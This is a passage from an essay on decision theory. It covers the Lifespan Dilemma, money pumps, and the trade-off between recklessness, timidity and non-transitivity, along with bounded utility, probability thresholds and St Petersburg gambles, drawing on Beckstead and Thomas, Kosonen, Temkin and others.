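Omega next improves the agent's prospect for free, to an 80 per cent chance of a lifespan given by a tower of ten tens. It then offers a tower with as many tens as that lifespan has years, in exchange for a penny and a reduction of one part in ten billion in the chance. Taken by itself, this is a better bargain than any of the swaps the agent accepted earlier, so an agent that refuses it has to explain why it accepted those.

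The dilemma grew out of Wei Dai's argument against unbounded utility. Dai pointed out that an agent whose utility for lifespan has no limit must be willing to give up an 80 per cent chance of a very long life for a minuscule chance of a sufficiently longer one. Most people would reject that swap if offered it in a single step. Yudkowsky added the chain of small swaps, which leads people to the same long shot by steps they find attractive. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a wiki entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, contrasts the direct choice, where the safe option seems better, with the end of the "garden path", where the long shot does.

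### One agent loses money and the other does not

The agent that pays the second penny has cyclic preferences. It prefers each ticket to the one before, yet prefers the first to the last. Omega makes money from it as the dean did from the job candidate. The enormous lifespans matter only because they make each step of the cycle attractive.

An agent with unbounded utility, by contrast, won't pay to go back at the end of the chain if it values the last ticket more than the first. It would also have swapped the first ticket directly for the last, so the long chain of trades did not mislead it. Its preferences are consistent, and nobody has money-pumped it. It will almost certainly die within the hour, and if it has time to learn that its ticket has failed, it will wish it had kept the first one. But anyone who loses a bet can regret taking it, even if the bet was well worth taking.

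Foresight may save the first agent, depending on how the offers come. Suppose a person prefers the later of two of the devil's tickets if its chance is at least half that of the earlier one, and otherwise prefers the earlier one. This person prefers ticket 692 to ticket 0, but ticket 0 to ticket 693. Suppose also that the devil leaves at the first refusal and the person knows he has planned 50,000 trades. Reasoning backwards, the person would stop at ticket 49,307, which is 693 trades from the end. Given that, they would stop 693 trades earlier still, and so on down to ticket 104. The person therefore makes 104 trades and has a 90 per cent chance of living for 10¹⁰⁴ years. But the stopping point depends on how many trades the devil has planned, even though the person never gets near the last one. If he had planned 50,100, they would have stopped at ticket 204.

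The same person still loses a penny to the upfront pump. The devil first offers to let them keep their one-year ticket for a penny, then offers ticket 1,000, and finally ticket 500. They prefer ticket 500 to their year, so they would accept the last offer if they reached it. They prefer ticket 1,000 to ticket 500, so they would accept the second offer instead of waiting for the last. But they prefer their year to ticket 1,000 even after paying a penny, so they pay at the first offer.

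### Recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity

Beckstead and Thomas prove that this kind of problem doesn't depend on their numbers or on expected utility theory. Their result covers any theory that ranks prospects by how good they are, and any type of payoff that can be arbitrarily large. The payoff could be years of life or, as Francis suggests in *Summary*, the number of lives each ticket saves.

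A theory is reckless if, for every finite payoff x and every positive probability p, however tiny, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure.

The definition of timidity depends on which falls in probability count as slight. A "standard of closeness" settles this by specifying which positive numbers are close to each other. It can be as strict as one likes, provided that q is close to p whenever p is close to q, and that the numbers close to p include all those in some small interval around p. A theory is timid if, by every such standard, there are a finite payoff x and two close probabilities p and q, with p greater than q, such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting any finite payoff y with probability q. In other words, according to a timid theory, no increase in the prize can make up for some slight falls in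 probability.

A theory is non-transitive if its ranking breaks the rule of transitivity for at least one set of three prospects.

To show that every theory has at least one of these properties, suppose that a theory is transitive and not timid. Because it isn't timid, there is some standard of closeness by which a larger prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Now take any sure payoff x and any tiny probability p. Choose a descending list of probabilities

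1 > p₁ > p₂ > … > pₖ = p

in which each is close to the next. Some payoff y₁ with probability p₁ is better than x for sure. Some payoff y₂ with probability p₂ is better than y₁ with probability p₁. Continuing down the list gives a payoff yₖ that, with probability p, is better than the prospect before it. By transitivity, yₖ with probability p is also better than x for sure. Since x and p could be anything, the theory is reckless.

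### Getting to the bottom in finitely many steps

The proof needs a finite list, but the permitted steps might shrink so quickly that the list never gets past some threshold. For example, a list that starts 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and keeps halving its distance from 0.5 never reaches 0.5.

The second condition on closeness deals with this. Let s be the lowest point that finite lists can reach or come arbitrarily near to on the way from 1 to p. Under every standard, the numbers in some interval around s must be close to s. Some finite list enters that interval, and one more slight step takes it to s. If s were above p, another slight step would go below it, which contradicts the choice of s. So s is p, and a finite list reaches it. In the example, once the list gets near enough to 0.5, it can step to 0.5 and then to a number just below. In mathematics, this is the compactness of the interval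 from p to 1.

Some philosophers hope to avoid recklessness by ignoring outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. Such a theory still has to rank two tickets whose chances lie just above and just below the threshold. If no prize is large enough to justify trading the first ticket for the second, the theory is timid. If some prize is large enough, the devil can offer it and the trades continue. Even if a threshold of 1 in 100,000 did stop the trades, it would not help the dying person much, because they would accept the first 11,507 trades and refuse the next only when their chance of surviving the night was already down to about 1 in 100,000.

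An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility is unbounded and timid if its utility is bounded. As in the choice between the sure $9 and the 1 per cent chance of a larger prize, a reckless agent takes any long shot if the prize is large enough, while a timid agent refuses some long shots however large the prize.

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't stop an agent from accepting every trade. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, an agent can give a good outcome less weight than its probability. A ticket that pays y with probability p is then worth r(p) × u(y), where r is the agent's risk function and u is its utility function. If r(p) = p², the agent is clearly risk-averse. With linear utility, ticket n is then worth 9.98ⁿ instead of 9.99ⁿ, which still increases with each ticket, so the agent accepts every trade.

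The argument also works with years of suffering instead of years of happiness. A negatively reckless person would accept many years of suffering for sure to avoid a minuscule chance of vastly more. A negatively timid person sometimes passes up a deal that would hugely reduce the suffering at stake but make it slightly more probable. Beckstead and Thomas find negative timidity harder to accept than positive timidity, since later years of misery don't seem any less bad than earlier ones.

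### Accepting the last ticket

Someone who accepts recklessness can say that our horror at the last ticket is a mistake. Nobody can picture 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life, so we may fail to appreciate how good the prize is. And if a stranger offered such a ticket, it would be sensible to suspect a trick, a hallucination or a mistake in the evidence. We are supposed to set these doubts aside when considering the example, but they may still influence our intuitions. Beckstead and Thomas, who also find recklessness troubling, allow that the reckless choice might be reasonable if the case were as simple as described. At least one reader of Yudkowsky's post found where the sequence of trades ends perfectly reasonable.

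But people can't picture the difference between 10⁴⁹⁹⁹⁹ and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years either. If intuition is unreliable about huge numbers, we should also distrust the feeling that each trade is favourable. The defender of recklessness can reply that the case for each trade doesn't depend on picturing the amounts, because it rests on the principle that ten times as much of something good is worth a 0.1 per cent cut in its probability. That seems fair, although most of the support for this principle comes from amounts that people can imagine, and the dispute is over whether it holds for all larger ones.

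Beckstead and Thomas give another argument, which applies even to people who think recklessness is probably wrong. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is true. They give some credence to several theories, each of which ranks prospects by its own utility function uᵢ, and they also want to maximise expected utility overall. If they always go along with the theories when those agree, then a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that their own utility function must be a weighted sum,

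u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

with every weight positive. If all the theories count larger payoffs as better and just one of the functions is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too, and the person must be reckless. Giving a reckless theory even a tiny credence is enough. One can take this as a reason to accept the last ticket, or as a reason not to treat uncertainty about values in this way. Beckstead and Thomas leave both options open.

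Recklessness also conflicts with a plausible principle of dominance, and it can lead to an obsession with infinite payoffs. Suppose a reckless person would give up 100 sure years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous finite lifespan. A one-in-a-trillion chance of living happily for ever is at least as good as that, so they should also prefer it to the 100 years. The same reasoning applies to any sure lifespan and any probability above zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly everything looking for an infinite payoff, because it never becomes quite certain that none exists.

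### Refusing one of the trades

Anyone who rejects the last ticket and wants to keep transitivity must think that some trade along the way was not an improvement. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post said where they would stop. One would refuse once the chance of survival had fallen to about 79 per cent, which takes some 12,600 swaps. Another suggested 75 per cent, or about 64,500 swaps, because a fall from 80 to 75 per cent is large enough to feel. A third asked why anyone would stop at one figure and not slightly below it, when a single further swap adds so much more life.

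One answer was that living longer makes no difference past a certain point. A commenter compared two of these lifespans to a billion dollars and a billion and one dollars. For someone who holds this view, the trades eventually stop being improvements, and refusing them requires no willpower.

The reader who stops at 75 per cent may be in a different position. If they still think the next ticket is better but refuse it because of where the series leads, they are following Quinn's advice to the self-torturer. They act sensibly, but their preferences are still circular. This reader in fact blamed the money pump on applying two attitudes at once, one that follows the arithmetic and one that gives special weight to dying soon. An agent that kept to either attitude would not pay to return to the start.

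Bounded utility gives a more principled reason to refuse. If a lifespan is already so good that hardly any improvement is possible, multiplying it by ten cannot justify even a slight extra risk. Francis thinks this might be tolerable where only one's own lifespan is at stake, since it isn't obvious that a life ten times as long is always worth a slightly greater chance of death. Refusing is much harder to accept when the tickets are for saving lives. Each new ticket multiplies the expected number of people saved by 9.99, and a rescuer who refuses it has to say that saving the extra people adds almost no value. Timidity about good outcomes also leads to extreme aversion to some risks and a strange sensitivity to events in distant galaxies.

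### Giving up transitivity

One can also accept that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin is best known for taking this possibility seriously. His *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014) argues from the length and intensity of pain, without using probabilities. He asks audiences whether it would be better to suffer one pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter, more intense pain. He then describes two very long lives. One contains two years of excruciating torture and fifteen mosquito bites a month, while the other has no torture but sixteen bites a month. Nearly everyone chooses the life without torture, however long the lives last.

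These answers conflict if transitivity holds. Starting from the torture, one can repeatedly make the pain slightly milder and much longer, until it is no worse than a monthly mosquito bite. By the first answer, each life in the series is better than the next, so by transitivity the life with two years of torture would be better than the life with one extra bite a month.

Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked give each of these answers. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, doubts that such judgements are part of common sense, at least when the trade-off is between different people. In the only relevant study he knew of, only a minority of respondents held both of the views that together produce the conflict, namely that benefits should be added up in some cases and that they should not be in others. He also cites psychological evidence that people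 undervalue saving large numbers from harm. A show of hands in a lecture theatre therefore seems weak evidence against transitivity, though the judgements may still be correct.

Temkin acknowledges that giving up transitivity would undermine expected utility theory, and with it much of game theory and economics. It would also undermine a great deal of everyday reasoning. Someone choosing between seven cars can compare two, drop the worse one, compare the winner with the next, and so on, finding the best car in six comparisons. This method is reliable only if no dropped car is better than the eventual winner. Voorhoeve thinks the more serious problem is that a circle leaves no acceptable choice, because every option is worse than some other.

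For many years Temkin argued that "better than" is not transitive. He now thinks this conclusion was too strong. His arguments show that transitivity and the two judgements about pain can't all be true, but not which one to give up. He compares himself to a juggler with several fragile balls who must let one drop and can't decide which. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity either, but they think it would be fair to become more confident in rejecting it, because their paper raises new problems for the alternatives and none for rejecting transitivity.

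Temkin suggests that transitivity could fail because goodness is "essentially comparative", meaning that how good an outcome is can depend on what we compare it with. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield gives the example of a meal whose value might depend partly on which other meals were possible, but denies that this undermines transitivity. Voorhoeve shows in detail how essentially comparative value can be compatible with transitivity. Suppose a rescuer can save one person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. On one view, a claim for help is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The rescuer might then choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions, whose claims are irrelevant when a life is at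 stake.

On this view, the ranking only looks circular, because helping the billions when their claims are relevant is a different outcome from helping them when their claims are irrelevant. If we list the two separately, the first is at the top of the ranking and the second is at the bottom.

A similar rule for the devil's tickets would ignore any ticket whose chance is less than half the best chance on offer. A person who followed it and could choose from all the tickets at once would take ticket 692. But if they considered one swap at a time without looking ahead, each new ticket would pass the test, because its chance is nearly as good as that of the ticket they hold. They would end up with ticket 50,000 and then pay a penny to get ticket 0 back. Describing the outcomes more finely can remove the cycle from their ranking, but it doesn't stop them from losing money this way.

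### Treating decision theory as an optional tool

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (Schwitzgebel 2024) proposes rejecting all three options. Schwitzgebel thinks formal decision theory is a model of rational choice that is useful for some decisions, and that going against it isn't always irrational. Physicists successfully use both quantum mechanics and general relativity, although nobody has reconciled them, and it would be unreasonable to apply both to every problem. People also made rational decisions long before anyone had a formal theory of them. Schwitzgebel thinks we may disregard what the theory implies below some vague level of probability, and he refuses to specify the level because he doesn't believe a precise one exists.

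The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments on the essay that the proof applies to informal theories too. If a person is disposed to answer every one of the devil's offers, those dispositions will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not anyone writes them down. Chappell added that if there is no right answer, the failure in these cases is in rationality itself, not in formal theory.

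Schwitzgebel replied that he needn't commit himself in advance. He thinks it reasonable to accept an early trade and refuse a much later one without having a rule for everything in between. If the devil appeared, the experience would upset so many of his beliefs that he can't predict what it would be reasonable to do. He also isn't sure whether someone who lived that long would still be him in the sense that matters, or whether the value of extra years simply adds up.

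These are good reasons to be unsure about the dying person's tickets. They have less force when the tickets save other people's lives, because the rescuer doesn't have to imagine living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. Leaving some comparisons open doesn't get around the proof either. A theory counts as timid if the safer ticket is merely "no worse" than the riskier one, which is true if the theory doesn't rank them. Schwitzgebel can say that he has no theory, and that having no verdict is better than having the wrong one, but a person offered another ticket by the devil still has to take it or refuse it.

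## Where an agent with bounded utility stops trading, and what stopping costs

An agent with bounded utility can say in advance which of the devil's tickets it will refuse. Suppose that dying tonight is worth 0 and that 10ⁿ years of happy life are worth

u(10ⁿ) = 1 − 2^−(n+1)

One year is then worth 0.5, ten years 0.75 and a hundred years 0.875. Each tenfold increase halves the gap to the upper bound of 1. Ticket n works with probability 0.999ⁿ, so its expected utility is 0.999ⁿ × (1 − 2^−(n+1)).

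| Ticket | Years | Utility of the years | Chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50000 | 1 | 0.50000 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.75000 | 0.99900 | 0.74925 |
| 4 | 10⁴ | 0.96875 | 0.99601 | 0.96488 |
| 7 | 10⁷ | 0.99609 | 0.99302 | 0.98914 |
| 8 | 10⁸ | 0.99805 | 0.99203 | 0.99009 |
| 9 | 10⁹ | 0.99902 | 0.99104 | 0.99007 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.99951 | 0.99004 | 0.98956 |

The agent makes eight trades. The ninth would add 0.00097 to its expected utility by offering a longer life and subtract 0.00099 by increasing the risk, so the agent keeps ticket 8. That ticket gives it a 99.2 per cent chance of living for 100 million years.

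That refusal is a close call, and a higher chance of winning would reverse it. A ticket with ticket 9's chance and a prize of 10¹⁰ years would be worth 0.99055, and the agent would accept it. But at a chance of 0.999¹⁰, no prize is large enough. The utility of any number of years is below 1, so the ticket is worth less than its chance, which is about 0.99004, and the agent already holds one worth 0.99009. More generally, an agent whose utility stays below 1 and who holds a ticket worth V refuses every ticket whose chance is V or less. The devil can't change this by making the prizes grow faster, as he could with the logarithmic agent.

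It also doesn't matter how many trades the devil has planned, or whether he presents the tickets singly or all together, because ticket 8 has the highest expected utility of them all. (A ceiling is no help with Satan's apple, where the loss comes from accepting infinitely many small offers.)

A ceiling on utility guarantees that the agent stops trading, but not that it stops while its risk of death is still low. If x years of life have utility x/(x + 1), the agent stops after three trades, with a 99.7 per cent chance of living a thousand years. If 10ⁿ years have utility 1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches the ceiling far more slowly, the agent makes 692 trades and has about an even chance of dying that night.

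### Reasons for a ceiling

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued for bounded utility in *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977), a comment on a debate about games with infinite expected payoffs. Lehmann summarises the argument in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. If utility were unbounded, then for any probability above zero, some prize would be good enough to justify giving up a long and happy life for a gamble that offers the prize with that probability and death otherwise. Aumann found this very unreasonable.

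One such refusal is enough to put an upper bound on utility. Suppose a person maximises expected utility, assigns death a utility of 0, and would never trade a long and happy life for a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of any prize and death otherwise. Then no outcome can have more than a million times the utility of that life. The argument doesn't explain why the person should refuse, and someone who accepts the devil's last ticket will not share the intuition that they should.

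Lehmann thinks the argument works against unbounded utilities but not against infinite ones. A long and happy life might have infinite utility and be the best possible outcome, in which case no prize would justify risking it. But someone who valued it this way would be reckless with anything less valuable. In Lehmann's example, a patient who will otherwise die within weeks can have an operation that brings either a long and happy life or immediate death. He thinks the patient could rationally choose the operation however small its chance of success. By the same reasoning, someone holding the one-year ticket could swap it for any chance at all of a long and happy life.

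Another reason for a ceiling is that extra years may add less and less value. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams, the philosopher, for the classic statement that the value of further life is limited, though they doubt this themselves. Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee a ceiling, since under logarithmic utility each extra year adds less than the one before, yet the total grows without limit. In the example above, successive tenfold increases add 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, which total only 0.5.

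*The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* describes a finite limit on utility as psychologically plausible. Such a limit may well fit how people feel about money or years of their own lives, but its psychological plausibility is a weaker reason to think that the millionth person saved from death matters less than the first.

Someone might instead value every year equally and refuse the ninth trade out of caution. Expected utility theory allows this, because its utility function can reflect an attitude to risk as well as the value of outcomes. Buchak's risk-weighted theory separates the two and represents caution with a risk function instead. That function never reduces a positive probability to zero, so without a ceiling on utility, a large enough prize can make up for any amount of risk aversion. Buchak's theory therefore needs a bound too, and Beckstead and Thomas think this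 is most naturally a bound on how good the outcomes are. With r(p) = p² and the utilities in the table, a follower of Buchak stops at ticket 7, one trade earlier than the expected-utility maximiser.

### The raffle and the coin toss

The bounded agent's refusals look less sensible when the prizes are other people's lives. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle that gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid theory might imply that this is no worse than a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of people. One could defend this by saying that a thousand lives are a lot to put at even slightly greater risk.

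They answer by breaking the change into small steps. In the first step, the winning ticket saves 10,000 people instead of 1,000, but the rescue mechanism has a 1 per cent chance of failing and saving only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails. Each step multiplies the number saved by ten unless the mechanism fails, in which case it saves one fewer person. After a thousand steps, the ticket has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and it saves nobody if the mechanism fails. If every step is an improvement and transitivity holds, the last version is better than the first.

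The bounded agent must therefore refuse a step. If saving n people has utility n/(n + 1,000,000), the agent accepts eleven steps, which bring the number saved in a success to 100 trillion. The twelfth would raise that number to a quadrillion, adding only 0.000000009 to the utility of a success, but saving one fewer person in a failure would lower utility by about 0.000001. That loss is about 111 times the gain, and a success is only 99 times as likely as a failure, so the agent refuses.

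The agent can reply that it refuses only when the numbers are far larger than any population that has ever existed. This is a good reply for practical purposes, but the same agent still oddly treats saving eight billion people as barely better than saving 800 million. Raising the ceiling would correct this, but it would also make the agent accept longer odds. If a sure payoff is worth u and the ceiling is M, the agent is certain to refuse a long shot, whatever the prize, only if its chance of success is u/M or less. With a high enough ceiling, a bounded agent will accept almost anything that a reckless one would. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, makes a similar point about her example of a disastrous long shot, which needs only a very high upper limit on utility and a very low lower one.

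The trade-off also appears in a choice between two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the upper bound, the agent chooses A to avoid one second of misery. With the function x/(x + 1), the additional years in B add only about 10⁻¹⁰ to utility. If a second of misery lowers utility by as much as an average second of the first year raises it, the loss is more than 150 times the gain. The agent in the ticket table would choose B because its utility rises more slowly, but it would make the same kind of mistake, if it is one, once the smaller prize reached 10²⁵ years.

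Here the best reply may be that nobody has a reliable opinion about 10⁸⁰ years. That reply works less well against Kosonen's versions, which are disturbing even without imagining an immensely long life. In one, heads creates a very large number of happy lives and tails gives someone a headache. A bounded agent can refuse to multiply the happy lives many times over if tails would then give two people headaches. If utility also has a lower limit, the agent can accept enormously more unhappy lives on heads in return for one more lollipop on tails.

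Kosonen raises another problem for agents who add up everyone's well-being and put a ceiling on the utility of the total. They will sometimes choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose eight billion people can either have one unit of well-being each for certain, or face a single coin toss that gives them all three units each or nothing. If each person's interests depend on expected well-being, the toss is better for everyone. But if the utility of total well-being T is T/(T + 1,000,000), the certain option has a utility of 0.9999 and the toss has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the agent chooses the certain option, which is worse for everyone.

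### Distant galaxies and doubtful histories

How close the world is to the ceiling may depend on events that nobody can influence. Suppose it was already extremely good because of wonderful civilisations in remote galaxies. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then have only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity leads to this kind of problem even if it doesn't come from a ceiling. They compare three prospects, in which the numbers are lives of high quality:

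| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

N is a trillion times n, and q is less than a trillionth of p. Going from B to C slightly lowers the chance that anybody exists and greatly raises the number of people who might exist. On a timid theory, C is not better than B in at least one case like this.

Now suppose that the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy and that nothing we do affects them. If we do nothing, we get A. Choosing B adds n lives with the tiny probability q, while choosing C adds a trillion times as many with a probability over a trillion times greater. C seems obviously better, but the theory implies that it isn't. For an agent with bounded utility, the n distant lives already bring utility in the first column close to its upper bound, so N more lives add almost nothing there.

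This objection is weak against a ceiling on the value of one's own lifespan, because no part of a person's life takes place in a remote galaxy without their knowledge. For lives in general, the natural reply is to count only the difference that one's own action makes, which leaves the distant people out of the calculation. Beckstead and Thomas refer to separate work by Hilary Greaves and colleagues that criticises this approach. Counting only the difference also makes the verdict depend on what counts as one action. An agent that starts again from zero at each rescue will value two rescues more highly when it considers them separately than as a package.

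The remaining objection is that timid theories recommend long shots of their own. In Beckstead and Thomas's "lingering doubt" case, the people of a utopia have good evidence that life was also excellent in the past, but their historians can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. The other would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

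An agent with bounded utility may choose the second policy. Suppose that if the official history is true, the world is within 10⁻¹² of the utility ceiling, so benefiting everyone adds less than 10⁻¹². If the conspiracy theory is true, the world is much further from the ceiling, and benefiting a few people adds 10⁻⁵. Even if the chance of a conspiracy is only one in a million, the second policy has an expected gain of 10⁻¹¹, more than ten times that of the first.

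The bounded agent can fairly point out that this isn't reckless. A reckless agent gives up a wonderful life for almost no chance of a better one, while the bounded agent gives up an improvement that it thinks hardly matters. But a modest benefit to everyone alive does seem to matter, and the agent disagrees only because of what happened to people who are now dead. The agent could again avoid this result by counting only the difference it makes, but that has the drawback already mentioned.

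### Ignoring small probabilities

Another option is to leave utility unbounded and disregard very unlikely outcomes, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the early eighteenth century. Kosonen reports several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which is a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. If utility is linear in years, an agent using these thresholds would stop trading with the devil after about 9,200, 11,900 and 35,200 trades, respectively.

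The simple version of this rule fails because every possible outcome may be unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas imagine receiving a random number of years between 0 and 1. Every exact number has a probability of zero, so the rule would ignore all of them. Even with a 50 per cent chance of ten happy years, those years might go in countless slightly different ways. If we list these separately, each falls below the threshold, and the offer seems worthless.

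Beckstead and Thomas construct tail discounting as a better version. It discounts an outcome according to where it lies in the range, instead of according to its own probability. For a threshold ε, a payoff is in the right tail if the chance of getting it or something better is below ε, and in the left tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is below ε. The theory compares prospects by their expected value given that the payoff is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the random number of years is worth as much as the range from 0.01 to 0.99. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years still counts in full, however finely we divide that outcome.

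Buchak's theory also yields this one if the risk function is extreme. The function stays infinitesimally close to 0 for probabilities up to ε, then rises in a straight line, and stays infinitesimally close to 1 from 1 − ε upwards. The theory lets an agent be timid without bounding utility, and it gives ordinary answers in the coin-toss cases, where all the probabilities are moderate.

If a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, it is no better than a chance of creating a single life that is a trillionth of a per cent above it. The agent also still takes long shots above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, the agent will give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one, which seems hardly less objectionable than doing so for a 0.00001 chance. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a vague threshold might help, since it is also vague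 which long shots are objectionable.

### Charging an agent for its threshold

An exploiter can profit from the threshold. Under the simple rule with a threshold of 1 per cent, an agent that values every dollar equally considers a 0.9999 per cent chance of $1 million worthless, but would pay thousands of dollars to raise the chance to 1 per cent. The exploiter collects the fee and almost certainly gives up nothing in return. Kosonen describes this kind of trade but doesn't think it is the worst problem, because the agent does get a slightly better chance for its money.

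In her "Independence Money Pump", the agent gets nothing. The pump exploits a violation of Independence, which occurs because mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third can push the probability of one prospect's prize below the threshold and leave the other's above it. Suppose the agent has a ticket with a 1.5 per cent chance of winning $100.

1. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to take 10 cents and make no further offers.
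2. If the agent declines and its ticket wins, the exploiter offers to exchange the $100 for a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and nothing on tails.

The agent would accept the coin toss, which has an expected value of $500. If it declines the first offer, it therefore has a 0.75 per cent chance of winning $1,000, which it ignores. The original ticket's chance of winning is above the threshold, and the ticket is worth $1.50 to the agent, so it pays 10 cents to keep a ticket it could have kept for free by declining both offers. The same figures work against an agent that uses tail discounting, and the exploiter can adapt them to any threshold.

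A myopic agent avoids the loss by ignoring the second offer until it comes, but Kosonen exploits it by reversing the trades. The agent now starts with the 0.75 per cent chance of $1,000 and pays 10 cents to swap it for the 1.5 per cent chance of $100. If the ticket wins, it accepts the coin toss, so overall it has paid 10 cents for the prospect it started with.

A resolute agent would plan to keep the $100, which sounds reasonable. Kosonen replies with a version of the pump in which the agent risks catastrophe. There is a 2 per cent chance that the agent will face a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 51 per cent chance of $1. Otherwise it gets $1. The overall chance of catastrophe is 0.98 per cent, so the agent ignores it and treats the prospect as a sure dollar.

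If the gamble comes up, the exploiter will let the agent give it up and receive nothing. The agent would agree, since a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe is far too large to ignore. But viewed from the start, agreeing would leave only a 98 per cent chance of a dollar, so the agent pays a cent to prevent the later offer. A resolute agent can save the cent only by keeping the gamble if it comes up, which means accepting a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, however terrible, for the sake of a dollar.

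I find it hard to see how a defender of thresholds could accept that.

Kosonen adds that a non-resolute agent would make the same choice if it could bind itself at the start. The preference is therefore alarming even to someone who doesn't think losing money to an exploiter is a sign of irrationality.

She also considers rules designed to avoid the loss. One forbids the agent to pay for a plan it could keep for free. The exploiter then starts the agent with the 0.75 per cent chance of $1,000 and sells the 1.5 per cent chance of $100 at two prices. The ticket costs 10 cents with a later offer of a coin toss and 20 cents without that offer. The agent knows it would accept the coin toss, so it pays 20 cents for a ticket it could have had for 10 by turning the toss down. The rule permits this because the agent never had that ticket for free. A stricter rule forbids paying more than necessary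 for any plan, but the exploiter can get around it by slightly changing the probabilities, so that the cheaper and more expensive plans are not quite the same.

In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) concludes that the Independence pump undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities, and notes that much of the argument extends to other theories that violate Independence. Buchak's theory is one of them, even with a ceiling on utility. In her thesis, Kosonen allows that people who reject Independence for other reasons might still protect themselves by being resolute. An agent that maximises expected utility with a ceiling doesn't need to be resolute, because it satisfies Independence and would turn down the first offer in each of these pumps.

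## Swapping St Petersburg tickets: a pump against unbounded utility

The Independence pump doesn't work on an expected-utility maximiser whose utility has no upper bound either, and the devil's tickets never make such an agent pay for something it already had. To take its money, an exploiter can use a prospect with infinitely many outcomes. The best-known example is the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket holder gets $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and, in general, 2ⁿ dollars if it takes n.

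Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, work out what a ticket is worth to Lin, who values every dollar equally and maximises expected utility whenever a prospect has finitely many possible outcomes. They begin with a shortened ticket that pays nothing if the first n tosses all land tails. Its expected value in dollars is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n

The full ticket never pays less than the shortened one and may pay more, so by dominance it is worth more than n dollars to Lin. This is true for every n, so she prefers the ticket to any finite sum of money. But the ticket can only pay a finite sum. Whether she wins $16 or any other possible prize, she will end up with an amount she would have refused for the ticket before the toss.

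Valuing each extra dollar less than the last doesn't prevent this. With the logarithmic utility function from the first table, prizes of $99, $9,999 and $99,999,999 have utilities of 2, 4 and 8, and a ticket's later prizes can keep doubling in utility. Any unbounded utility function allows such a series of prizes.

Russell and Isaacs show that the ticket can't have infinite value either. Suppose Lin values true love more than any amount of money. If she traded it for the ticket, she would be certain to lose, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite amount. Every sure thing is therefore either better or worse than the ticket. A one-in-six chance of $1 is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and a mint could make a coin of that value, although none exists. But no new outcome could have the same value as the St Petersburg ticket, so a theory can't assign the ticket a utility even if it allows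 infinite ones.

### Recklessness and two kinds of dominance

Beckstead and Thomas build a similar gamble from recklessness alone, without assuming expected utility theory. On a reckless theory, a large enough prize can make up for any fall in probability. So for any payoff x₀, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. The gamble offers a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ for each n ≥ 1.

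For an agent that values every unit equally, the prizes could start like this:

| n | Chance of xₙ | Prize xₙ | Expected value of that chance alone | Previous payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 13 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 105 | 13.125 | 13 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1,681 | 105.06 | 105 |

Each chance on its own is better than getting the previous payoff for sure. The whole gamble is at least as good as any one of these chances, so it is better than every payoff it can have.

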